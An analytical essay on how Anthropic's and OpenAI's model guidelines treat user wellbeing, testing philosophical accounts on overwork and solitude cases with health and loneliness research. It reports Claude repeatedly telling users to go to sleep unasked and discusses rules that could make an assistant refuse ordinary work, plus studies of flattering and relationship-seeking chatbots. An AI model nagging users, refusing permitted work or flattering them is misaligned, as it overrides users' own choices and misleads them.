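Anthropic's assumptions about wellbeing are clearer from its separate headings than from the wording under them. Wellbeing has its own heading, which implies that something can be good for users beyond what they ask for or aim at. On a pure desire account, that heading would be redundant once Claude had considered the user's immediate desires, final goals and informed wishes. The heading for autonomy similarly implies that people don't always choose what is best for them, since otherwise Anthropic would not need to tell Claude both to care about their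 wellbeing and to respect their decisions.

The passage on accumulated wisdom partly describes what the extra good might be. Anthropic counts flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and treats honesty, real connection and support for a person's growth as signs of care. It adds that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. Much of this list concerns things that are bad for people, which people agree on most easily. "Growth" is more contentious, since a perfectionist could use it to justify teaching financial modelling to a founder who only wants a spreadsheet.

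OpenAI relies more on informed desire and capability. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user might decide "as a decision the user has already made". The user therefore does the reflecting and makes the decision, whereas a phrase like "endorse on reflection" leaves open who reflects.

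OpenAI's 2025 statement is less consistent than its slogans suggest. "Thrive" sounds like part of an objective list account, but OpenAI adds "in all the ways you want", which ties thriving to the user's desires. OpenAI later proposes a single test of whether people would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. The answer depends on what those people think is good for their loved one, so a founder's mother and co-founder could give opposite answers about the same conversation.

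OpenAI also said that it tracked whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A 2026 Stanford study in *Science* gives a reason to doubt this. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, reports that the study's participants trusted flattering replies more and said they were more likely to return for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise to the other person in the scenario. So neither return visits nor "feeling better off" can show whether ChatGPT helped users or flattered them.

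### How easily a user can switch a rule off

A rule about wellbeing also has to specify what can override it. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) made as many instructions as possible "guidelines", partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. But a "user-level" default holds until the user or the operator explicitly changes it. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps this distinction.

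Suppose OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to mention rest to people who describe 80-hour weeks. If this were a guideline, a founder who wrote "just the slides, quickly" would probably have overridden it. If it were a user-level default, ChatGPT would still mention rest unless the founder had told it not to. Both versions could be based on the same account of wellbeing.

### A case the rules leave open

In Claude's prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to try, in ambiguous cases, to make sure that the user is happy and is going about things "in a healthy way". These two aims usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a founder working another 80-hour week says at 2 a.m. that this is the best year of their life. The founder is happy, at least by their own report, but is sleeping too little. Pressing them about sleep would serve their health but make them somewhat less happy, and Anthropic doesn't rank the two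 aims.

The surrounding instructions make the case harder. Anthropic tells Claude not to speculate about users' motivations or make claims about their mental state unless they ask, so Claude can't decide that the founder's cheerfulness is denial. Claude is also told not to facilitate self-destructive behaviours "such as addiction, self-harm, disordered or unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise", even when the person requests this. Overwork isn't among the examples, but "such as" leaves the list open. If chronic overwork counts as self-destructive, Claude should arguably refuse to finish the deck; otherwise, it can finish the deck without comment. Most people would find the refusal absurd, and Claude is also supposed to treat users as capable adults. But readers have to rely on common sense to reach that judgement, because the rule's wording doesn't exclude a refusal.

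The Model Spec gives a clearer answer in the founder's case. The model may mention something the founder has overlooked, and the founder then decides. The Spec is less clear about when a remark is "appropriate", the word OpenAI uses. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email fits this criticism, since nearly everyone has regretted sending one. The founder's case is harder, because people who worked 80-hour weeks to build a company look back on them in very different ways.

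### Western individualism and human rights

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised a broader objection on the website Lawfare the day after Anthropic published the constitution. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the constitution aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Anthropic's stated values include individual privacy, individual wellbeing and people's right to self-determination, whereas many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony first. Rozenshtein, whose author's note now lists Anthropic as an employer, credits the company with admitting that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

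The audit supports part of this charge. The sentences on autonomy and reflective endorsement make each user the judge of their own life. But the founder's parents might have put their savings into the company and expect a say in how their child runs it. In some families, the right question at 2 a.m. is what the family would endorse, and none of the passages in the table includes that question. The accounts themselves are more flexible. On a desire account, a wish to honour one's parents counts like any other wish, and an objective list can include being a good son or daughter.

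Deferring to family by default would also have a drawback, because the people who most needed to escape that deference would have to ask Claude to stop, and they may be the least able to. A user who does want Claude to give weight to the family's views can say so in a sentence. This seems a good reason to keep the individual as the judge, but it doesn't justify assuming that every user wants advice addressed to them alone. Many people will never correct that assumption if it is the default.

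Wimmer and colleagues, writing for the Integrity Institute, object that Anthropic never defines terms such as "harm", "safe" and "ethical", though it describes Claude's psychological security in some detail. They recommend basing the definitions on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' guiding principles for business. They also looked up the 17 outsiders whom Anthropic credits with comments on the constitution. As far as they could tell, almost all were men, all were based in the United States or Europe, and none was an expert in human rights.

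Human rights would give the terms a public source that no company wrote. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't have perfectly universal authority, because the United Nations adopted it in 1948, when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. Still, far more countries had a say in it than in anything written at an AI company. Article 24 gives everyone a right to rest and leisure, including reasonable limits on working hours. This right protects people who want to stop working and can't, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop, so in practice it works much like a capability. An assistant guided by it would consider whether an employer was forcing someone to work until 2 a.m., but would have little to tell a founder who was free to go home. The proposal therefore helps most with defining harm and least with ordinary unprompted remarks.

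### Why the companies prefer judgment

Anthropic's constitution, which Rozenshtein quotes, explains why the company mostly chose to cultivate good judgment and sound values that Claude applies in context, rather than have Claude follow clear rules and decision procedures. Anthropic kept seven absolute prohibitions and listed at least fourteen other values "in no particular order" for Claude to weigh. It hopes Claude will understand the considerations well enough that it could write any needed rules itself.

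Anthropic argues that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might generalise from the rule and come to see itself as something that cares more about "bureaucratic box-ticking" than about helping. A rule that Claude must mention sleep to every user after midnight would carry the same risk. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat ethics as an open subject and to spread its confidence across different views instead of adopting a fixed framework.

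Wimmer and colleagues dispute Anthropic's comparison of Claude to experienced senior professionals, who use judgment instead of checklists. Society trusts such professionals partly because they are licensed and can be sued or fired. Claude can't lose a licence for giving bad advice about overwork. The objection is fair, but it counts against giving Claude discretion in general and doesn't show that a fixed theory of wellbeing would do better.

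OpenAI has argued more for written rules than for judgment. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models often face questions on which people don't agree on a single moral answer, and that being more intelligent won't enable them to work out which trade-offs to make. Explicit rules give the public something to criticise and OpenAI something to test its models against. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By October its emphasis had shifted somewhat towards judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to understand human values well enough to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions run out.

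These are good reasons not to write a rule for every situation, but weaker reasons to leave wellbeing undefined. A company could tell its assistant that wellbeing means informed desire, or a short list of goods, and still let it judge what that implies for a particular founder. Uncertainty about which account is true is a better reason not to commit to one, but the assistant still has to reply to the founder despite that uncertainty.

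OpenAI defends explicit rules by pointing out that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the model should draw its lines, and the model would make all those decisions. An instruction to care about wellbeing has the same problem. In March OpenAI released test scenarios for checking its models against the Model Spec. Someone grading a reply to the founder could check whether it pointed out the forecast error, but to grade whether it served the founder's wellbeing, they would first have to choose an account of wellbeing themselves.

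## Trying the accounts on overwork

A grader who had settled on an account would still have to apply it. The founder's case is easier to judge beside two others. All three people work 80 hours a week and ask an assistant for help at 2 a.m.

- The founder wants the pitch deck finished for a meeting at nine.
- An employee wants help with a sales report that the manager expects by nine. The company has just dismissed two people from the team, and the employee is afraid of being next.
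- A researcher wants to fix a script so that an analysis will run. Nobody is waiting for the results, but the problem is finally giving way and the researcher has lost track of the time.

An assistant that went by the clock and the weekly hours would send all three the same remark.

### What long hours do to health

The best-known figures on deaths from overwork come from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that working 55 hours or more a week caused 745,194 deaths in 2016. About 398,000 were from stroke and 347,000 from heart disease, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2021).

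To reach the total, Pega and colleagues took relative risks from two reviews of earlier studies. The relative risk here is how often a disease occurs among people working long hours divided by how often it occurs among people working 35 to 40 hours a week. They combined these risks with national surveys of working hours to calculate what share of deaths would not have occurred without the long hours.

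| Hours a week | Relative risk of dying from heart disease (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk of having a stroke (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41–48 | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) |
| 49–54 | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) | 1.13 (1.00–1.28) |
| 55 or more | 1.17 (1.05–1.31) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) |

The reviewers found sufficient evidence of harm only at 55 hours or more, so an assistant has much better grounds for mentioning health to someone working 80 hours than to someone working 50. But the 55-hour category has no upper limit, so it includes both the founder's 80-hour week and a 56-hour week.

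The death toll is uncertain. The evidence that long hours make people more likely to die of a stroke was too weak to use, so Pega and colleagues used the relative risk of having a stroke instead. They also classified people by the longest hours they had worked over a period of years. When they used people's most common hours, the estimated number of deaths fell considerably. All the studies were observational, so something other than long hours may explain part of the difference in risk.

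Rugulies (2024), who helped produce the WHO–ILO estimates, reviews the dispute that followed in *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* and covers the critics' case at length. Kivimäki and colleagues, whose own 2015 analysis had found similar relative risks, argued that the evidence on heart disease was insufficient and suggested that the harm might be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position. A large Danish study found no clear increase in heart disease overall among people working more than 48 hours a week (relative risk 1.07, 0.94 to 1.21), but it did find an increase among low-status workers (1.27, 1.05 to 1.53). The difference between the status groups was not statistically significant. Another Danish study found no increase in strokes overall but more strokes caused by bleeding, and a later French study found the same pattern. The Danish threshold of 48 hours may explain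 some of the difference from the WHO–ILO results, since the WHO–ILO reviews also found little increase in risk below 55 hours.

UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026) reports a newer ILO estimate of more than 840,000 deaths a year. This isn't an update of the earlier figure, because it covers job strain, job insecurity, poor reward for effort, and bullying and harassment as well as long hours. Since the ILO lists job insecurity separately from long hours, the frightened employee faces a risk that the researcher may not.

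The ILO also warns that AI, digitalisation and remote work could intensify these risks, but the 840,000 deaths don't measure AI's contribution. If an assistant cuts the time needed to make a deck from four hours to ten minutes, the founder may go to bed or start a second deck. A study that timed only the first deck would record a large saving either way, so researchers need data on people's total hours to show whether AI shortens the working week.

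### The founder's own risk

A relative risk doesn't tell the founder how likely a stroke is. That also depends on the baseline, meaning the risk for someone of the same age who works ordinary hours:

extra risk = baseline × (relative risk − 1)

Suppose the founder is 35, and 30 in every 100,000 people of that age who work ordinary hours have a stroke each year. This baseline is illustrative, since the true one varies with sex, country and blood pressure. The extra risk is 30 × 0.35, or about 10.5 strokes a year per 100,000 people, roughly one in 9,500. The confidence interval for the relative risk gives a range of about 4 to 18 per 100,000.

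At age 65, with an illustrative baseline of 500 strokes per 100,000 people, the same relative risk adds 175 strokes, or about one for every 570 people. Pega and colleagues found no evidence that the relative risk changes with age, so they used one number for everybody. Both calculations assume that the long hours cause the extra strokes.

If an assistant told the founder "your hours raise your risk of a stroke by 35%", it would be reporting the research correctly, but it would probably frighten a 35-year-old more than the risk warrants. The absolute risk is more useful to report, though it is hardly a reason to stop working tonight.

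Mental health may matter more at that age. *The association between long working hours, shift work, and suicidal ideation* pooled earlier studies and found that people working 55 hours or more a week had 1.65 times the odds of suicidal thoughts of people working 40 or fewer. People working 41 to 54 hours had no statistically significant increase. Here too the hours may not be the cause, because serious debt might lead someone both to work longer and to despair.

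### Compulsive and engaged work

Psychologists distinguish between working long hours because you feel driven to and doing so because the work absorbs you. Taris and de Jonge (2023), in *Workaholism*, define workaholism as a strong compulsion to work combined with excessive effort, including persistent thoughts about work during time off. Questionnaires for it include statements such as "I feel guilty when I am not working on something." Work engagement is a positive state of energy, dedication and absorption, though an engaged person may work the same hours as a workaholic.

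Workaholism and work engagement seem to have different effects. Afota, Robert and Vandenberghe (2025), in *Workaholism, work engagement, and affective commitment*, surveyed 544 former students of a French business school three times, four months apart. Those who scored higher on workaholism tended to increase their hours, feel more overloaded and become more prone to depression. Engagement did not predict longer hours, and it was associated with a lower risk of depression and emotional exhaustion.

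Too much engagement may still be harmful. Shimazu, Schaufeli and colleagues (2018), in *Is too much work engagement detrimental?*, surveyed 1,967 Japanese employees twice, seven months apart. When the researchers compared engagement and distress at the same time, more engaged people were less distressed up to a point, but distress rose again at very high levels of engagement. Over the seven months, higher engagement predicted less distress even at the highest levels, though the effect was tiny (0.05 standard deviations). Seven months is also short compared with the years over which heart disease develops.

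People can be both engaged in their work and compulsive about it, so the researcher may not be simply engaged, or the founder simply compulsive. Taris and de Jonge describe "obsessive passion", in which people enjoy their work and also feel unable to leave it alone. They also cite a Norwegian study that found relatively high workaholism among managers and the self-employed, which makes compulsion somewhat more likely in a founder but is very weak evidence about this one. The number of hours someone works can't show whether they are engaged, compulsive or both. A remark such as "I feel sick if I take a Sunday off" is better evidence, though one sentence typed at 2 a.m. is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

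It is also unclear whether pointing out the compulsion would help. The possible remedies Taris and de Jonge list include telling workaholics about their behaviour and interviewing them to draw out their own reasons for changing. They found that nobody had tested these remedies systematically, and most research on workaholism measured people only once, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

### What each account would have the assistant write

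All four accounts have the assistant do the work but differ on what it should add. The list in the third row is health, friendship and achievement.

| Account | Founder | Frightened employee | Absorbed researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonic | "The deck is ready, and I've corrected the revenue forecast. Tomorrow will feel a lot better with some sleep." | "The report is finished and ready to send, so you can stop worrying about it tonight." | "The script runs now. Glad it's going well. Tomorrow could drag if you stay up much longer." |
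| Desire-satisfaction | "The deck is ready, and I've corrected the revenue forecast. You wanted to be sharp at nine, so you may want to leave the extra slides." | "The report is finished. Your manager asked only for the totals, so you can skip the appendix." | "The script runs now, and I've set up the next test." |
| Objective-list | "The deck is ready, and I've corrected the revenue forecast. Eighty hours a week leaves little room for sleep or friends. Does it ease off after this round?" | "The report is finished. These hours are costing you sleep and time with people, and I'm concerned about that." | "The script runs now, and it's a real step forward. Is there anyone you've been meaning to see once this is done?" |
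| Capability | "The deck is ready, and I've corrected the revenue forecast. I can write up how it works so a colleague can do the next one." | "The report is finished. Would it cause trouble if the next one came at noon? I can draft a message asking." | "The script runs now. I've saved notes so you can stop anywhere and pick it up again." |

The accounts agree most about the founder. Under all of them, the assistant corrects the forecast and adds something about the hours or the next deck. They differ more about the researcher. The desire account gives the assistant no reason to mention rest, because the researcher wants to continue and has no meeting at stake. On the capability account, the researcher is already free to stop, and the notes only make stopping easier. Only the objective-list account gives the assistant a reason to bring up friends with somebody who is content and hasn't mentioned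 them. An assistant using Fletcher's list, which leaves out health, would have that reason too, but would value sleep only for the sake of other goods.

On the objective-list account, the employee's overwork is the worst case, and it is also the one where the account is least useful. The founder and the researcher may at least achieve something by losing sleep, while the employee may only produce a report that nobody reads. But the employee already knows that the hours are bad, and hearing it again from an assistant changes nothing.

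The desire account has a different difficulty with the employee, who wants to finish the report only because of the threat. Counting that as an ordinary desire makes the manager's demand look like the employee's own project. A desire theorist can reply that the employee's underlying desire is to keep a secure job, and that the report is a means to it. On this reply, the assistant should look for less demanding ways to protect the job, such as leaving out an appendix nobody requested.

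Compulsion is harder for the desire account to handle. Much like the addict in Parfit's example, a compulsive worker has a strong daily urge but gets little pleasure from satisfying it. To discount that urge, the assistant would need to know whether the founder wants to live this way. If the founder believes the compulsion improves their performance, the assistant could also mention that Taris and de Jonge found virtually no evidence that workaholics perform better than other people.

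### Enjoyed overwork

A hedonist objects to 80-hour weeks only if they make somebody feel worse, and in the researcher's case they may not.

Suppose four more hours of work would feel like +3 an hour and sleep counts as zero, so the researcher gains 12 point-hours by staying up. If tiredness lowers the next day's mood by one point for 15 waking hours, the loss is 15 and going to bed is slightly better. If it lowers mood by only half a point, the loss is 7.5 and staying up is better. The assistant would have to know how much a short night lowers the researcher's mood, which varies a good deal from person to person.

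Now suppose an assistant stops working at 2 a.m. to protect the employee's sleep, so the employee must finish the report alone or go to bed. Four hours of anxious work at −3, followed by a tired day, add up to a loss of 12 + 15 = 27 point-hours. But losing the job might lower the employee's mood by one point for 15 hours a day over 90 days, a loss of 1,350 point-hours. If going to bed raises the chance of dismissal by more than two percentage points, the employee is better off staying up. On these invented figures, the hedonic account can favour going to bed for someone who is enjoying the night and staying up for someone who is miserable. It also counts heavily against withholding help, since the assistant could finish the report in minutes and spare the employee the choice.

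Over months, the researcher's whole way of life may count as good on the hedonic account. The findings of Afota and of Shimazu and their colleagues suggest that being engaged in one's work does not, on average, lead to later depression or distress, at least within a year. The researcher will probably have fewer friends, but a hedonist counts that as a loss only if it makes the researcher feel worse. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong with a contented life of 80-hour weeks and no friends will need an objective list or a claim about the researcher's deeper desires to explain what.

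Some of the harm from overwork may also be hidden. The very engaged employees in Shimazu and colleagues' study reported more distress at the time, so absorption and strain can occur together. An assistant that judged the researcher's mood by cheerful messages about a working script would miss such strain.

### Whether the employee could stop

On the capability account, the researcher and the employee are in opposite positions even though they work the same hours, because the researcher is free to stop working and the employee can't stop without risking the rent.

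The difference also seems to affect health. *Work hard and sleep better* followed 205 Chinese workers for a month and found that workaholism predicted sleep problems, mainly because people felt they had work responsibilities in the evening. The link was weaker among people with more say over how they worked. *It's Been a Hard Day's Night* cites a study in which moderate overtime was associated with poorer wellbeing only when people faced high demands and had little autonomy. A hedonist or an objective-list theorist therefore has a reason to care whether the employee could stop, even if they don't think freedom is good in itself. The same paper cites studies reporting that weeks of 61 hours or more can severely damage health, so the researcher's freedom doesn't make 80 hours safe.

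The assistant doesn't know some of the facts that determine whether the employee could stop. The manager may dismiss anyone who misses a deadline, or may have said "by nine" without thinking about it. A short message asking for a later deadline could show that the employee has overestimated the danger and can stop, but if the danger is real, it could get them fired. The assistant can draft the message, but the employee should decide whether to send it, and probably shouldn't make that decision at 2 a.m.

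If the threat is real, the employee's options come from things outside the conversation, such as savings, another job offer, a union or working-time laws, which differ by country. An assistant can help with some of these, for example by looking up the law on dismissal or improving a CV, but it can't change how the manager behaves. UN News reports that the ILO wants governments, employers and workers to deal with the causes of such risks together. Advising individual employees about bedtime doesn't address those causes, and may even lead them to think the long hours are their own failing.

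No manager is keeping the researcher up, but someone who feels guilty whenever they stop may be less able to stop than they appear. In the capability account, such guilt is a personal conversion factor, like never having learned to ride a bicycle. An assistant can ask "Is this a good place to leave it?" and learn something from the answer. It should be slow to conclude that someone isn't free to stop when they say they are, because concluding this too readily would let it overrule anyone who likes their job.

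### When Claude told users to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, Claude became known for bringing up sleep whether or not it was relevant. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit describing the behaviour. The messages ranged from a simple "get some rest" to repeated and more personal ones, including "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…". One user reported that Claude often did this "at like 8:30 in the morning" and suggested carrying on the next morning. Some people found the reminders thoughtful, and others found them annoying. An article on longform.social traces them back to at least March and quotes a programmer who complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool.

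Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. According to Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*, he also said that Claude often recommended sleep to Anthropic's own staff in the daytime and could be "too coddling at times".

Several explanations circulated, and nobody has established which is right:

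- Anthropic built it in to promote users' wellbeing. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) reports that the company described it as a quirk rather than a built-in feature.
- Anthropic wanted to save computing power. The company had suffered outages as demand grew, but Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks this unlikely, because Claude doesn't receive information about a user's usage and Anthropic had just arranged to get more capacity.
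- Claude was repeating its training data. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that it had read a great deal about people needing sleep and produced similar phrases in similar situations.
- A hidden system prompt was responsible. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, raised this possibility. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so outsiders can at least check those for instructions about rest.
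- The conversation was running out of room. Derikiants also suggested that Claude might produce closing phrases such as "good night" when it neared the limit on how much text it can take into account.
- Safety training had a side effect. Gadget Review presents this as the company's view, but McAllister's quoted words don't mention it. Anthropic does reward its models in training for responses that fit its idea of Claude's character, so an excess of concern could have come from there.

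If conversation length were the cause, the messages would cluster late in long conversations at any hour, including 8:30 a.m. If Claude were imitating its training data, the messages would tend to follow talk of tiredness or late nights. Anthropic could compare these two explanations by varying the length of a conversation separately from what the user says in it.

It is also unclear whether later models stopped doing this. The longform.social article describes a new complaint alongside McAllister's promise of a fix, but forum complaints can't show how often a model does something, and a lack of them wouldn't show that it had stopped.

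Sleep is good for people on nearly any account of wellbeing, but the morning messages telling users to go to bed were still wrong for most of those who received them. The assistant needed to know the user's local time, but that alone would not have been enough, because a nurse coming off a night shift might welcome being told to go to bed at 8:30 a.m. At 2 a.m., the same message would interrupt the researcher, tell the founder something obvious and leave the employee feeling worse about a night they couldn't avoid.

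The episode is weaker evidence about how to write a default. Without knowing why Claude nagged users, nobody can say that an instruction to care about wellbeing caused it, or that a different account would have prevented it. If the length of the conversation was the cause, Claude might have said good night just as often under rules that didn't mention users' wellbeing.

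## Trying the accounts on solitude

Nearly everyone needs about the same amount of sleep, but people differ widely in how much company they need, so an assistant that comments on a user's social life without being asked is more likely to be wrong than one that comments on their sleep.

Someone who lives alone has six invitations for the next two months, including several dinners and a birthday. They ask an assistant to write messages declining all six, then to plan two months at home by themselves. Three quite different people could send this request in the same words:

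- A contented person has had a crowded year and wants to read, walk and repaint the kitchen.
- A bereaved person lost their partner in the spring and can't face another table of couples.
- An anxious person would like to go but dreads such evenings, expecting to say something stupid.

### Being alone and being lonely

Solitude is being alone, while loneliness is the distress of having less company than one wants, and either can occur without the other. *Experiences of Loneliness Across the Lifespan*, a review of interview studies, quotes someone with "a huge amount of friends" who felt immensely lonely among them. Psychologists call having less time alone than one wants "aloneliness", which may be the contented person's complaint about the past year.

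The best-known figures concern loneliness. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), the report of its Commission on Social Connection, estimates that one in six people feel lonely and that loneliness led to 871,000 deaths a year between 2014 and 2019. In a world of about 7.5 billion people, that is roughly one death a year for every 1,400 lonely people. An assistant that quoted the 871,000 deaths to the contented person would be warning them about a condition they don't have.

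In *Balance between solitude and socializing*, Weinstein, Vuorre and colleagues (2023) measured time alone directly. For 21 days, 178 adults aged 35 and over in Britain and the United States recorded what they had done each day and whether they had been in contact with anyone, in person, by phone or by text. They also rated the day. The differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 6.

| Rating | A day spent entirely alone, compared with a day with no solitude | A person always alone, compared with a person never alone |
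| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | +0.61 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction with the day | −0.47 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Stress | −0.42 | −1.11 |
| Feeling free and unpressured | +0.32 | +0.80 |

People felt lonelier on days they spent alone, but those who spent more time alone over the three weeks were not lonelier overall. This latter result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.70 points less lonely to 0.66 points more. The more freely people had chosen their time alone, the less lonely it made them. The researchers had expected a tipping point beyond which solitude becomes harmful but found none, so they offer no number of hours that an assistant could use as a threshold.

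A company that picks an account of wellbeing is in effect picking which rows of this table matter. A hedonist would look at loneliness and stress, which give opposite results. Someone who thinks wellbeing is people's own judgement of their lives would look at satisfaction. Feeling free is closest to the capability account, though it doesn't measure the options people actually have. On an objective list that includes friendship, the hours without company may matter whatever the ratings.

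### What people believe about being alone

The effect of solitude also seems to depend on what people expect from it. The University of Michigan's *The loneliness paradox* (2025) describes research by Micaela Rodriguez, Ethan Kross and colleagues, who found that people who think being alone is harmful tend to feel lonelier after spending time alone, while people with a more positive view tend to feel better. The pattern held across nine countries. The researchers also read 144 articles in leading American newspapers and found that the articles were ten times more likely to describe being alone as harmful than as beneficial.

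The beliefs may partly result from the loneliness, because people who have bad experiences of solitude will probably come to think it is bad for them. An experiment by Rodriguez, Pratt and colleagues (2023), *Solitude can be good—If you see it as such*, avoids this problem by giving lonely people different passages to read before leaving them alone for ten minutes. Those who read about the benefits of solitude had a larger increase in calm, pleasant feelings than those who read something unrelated. Reading that loneliness is common made no significant difference.

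The experiment lasted ten minutes, far less than two months, but it suggests that an assistant's remarks can change how solitude feels, so a warning about isolation might itself do some harm. PsyPost's *Calling time alone me time boosts positive feelings and improves perceptions* reports a similar effect from calling time alone "me-time" rather than "isolation". An assistant could reasonably avoid the word "isolation" with all three people, but calling the bereaved person's two months "me-time" would be crass.

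### From averages to one person

An average of +0.61 is compatible with very different effects on individuals. Suppose a day alone makes 40% of people two points lonelier and the other 60% 0.3 points less lonely. The average is then +0.62, almost what Weinstein and colleagues found, although hardly anyone's experience resembles it. The person asking for help could belong to either group.

The studies also measured shorter periods of solitude than this user is planning. Someone who has a bad day alone can have lunch with a friend the next day, but this user would be turning down such invitations for two months. In Luo, Pauly and colleagues (2022), *Alternating time spent on social interactions and solitude in healthy older adults*, 118 people in Switzerland recorded their social contacts for 21 days. According to *No Time for Myself*, longer-than-usual conversations tended to come between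 longer-than-usual spells alone. The contented person may be alternating in the same way over longer periods, but this is a guess, because the conversations in that study lasted only 39 minutes on average.

The death toll is even less useful for judging a single case. Illness can keep people at home and make them lonely, so poor health may explain some of the link between loneliness and death.

### What each account implies

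On all four accounts, the assistant should write the six messages. If it refused, the anxious person would have to write them alone, and would probably dread that too. The accounts differ on what else the assistant should do.

On the hedonic account, the assistant has to predict how the two months will feel. The contented person has chosen the time freely and will probably enjoy it, so the assistant has little to add. The anxious person is harder to advise. Suppose each of the six dinners brings three hours of dread at −2 and three hours at the table at +1, a net loss of 3 point-hours. If the dread never eases, going to all six totals −18, and declining them all looks right. But if the dread halves and the evenings become twice as pleasant after the first two dinners, each of the other four is a net gain of 3, and going to all six totals +6.

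On these invented figures, accepting all six invitations is worthwhile only if the chance of improvement is above three in four. If the person can stop after two bad dinners, they lose at most 6, and a chance above one in two is enough. So a hedonist has a reason to suggest trying one or two invitations that are easy to leave early, but not to press for all six.

Under the desire-satisfaction account, the assistant should mostly defer. The contented person wants the time alone and gets it. The anxious person wants to stay at home but wishes they could go, and the assistant can act on that wish only if the person has expressed it. A remark such as "I wish I could face it" would justify offering help with a short visit. The bereaved person may want to be left alone without losing their friends. If two of the six invitations come from the same friend, the assistant can point this out and suggest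 one longer message instead of two brief refusals.

On an objective list that includes friendship, a lack of relationships is a loss even to a contented person, although this view faces the objection about goods that a person doesn't care about. The loss from skipping dinners for two months may be small, because the good on the list is friendship itself, and most friendships survive a quiet two months. Lists also include knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, which people often pursue alone. The assistant has a much stronger reason to mention friends if this is the fourth such retreat in a row, but it can know that only if it remembers earlier conversations.

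On the capability account, what matters is whether the person could have company if they wanted it, just as fasting differs from starving because the person could eat. Six invitations are good evidence that the contented person could have company, but weaker evidence that the anxious person could, since fear may keep them from accepting. Declining can also reduce future chances for company, because friends who are always refused may stop asking. The assistant can lower this risk by proposing a date in the third month or adding "please ask me again" to the replies. This is little trouble for the contented person, and the other three accounts give no reason to object as long as the user can delete the line.

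### When the assistant is the company

Someone who sees nobody for two months may well talk to the assistant every evening. The assistant then both helps to clear the person's calendar and takes up some of the freed time, and its makers may gain from the extra use. Researchers have run several trials on how such conversations affect loneliness.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays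 could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups give better evidence, and they showed small effects. Discussing personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than open-ended conversation did.

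In most trials that compared chatbots with another activity, the chatbots made little difference. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness among the 183 participants.

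UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling, but it reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a bot.

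Making an assistant friendlier doesn't seem to reduce loneliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four. Users of these versions were sadder when conversations ended and wanted AI companionship more in future, but their loneliness and social connection were no better. Their mood after each chat was about 2.5 points higher, so a team judging by that measure would have chosen the friendlier versions.

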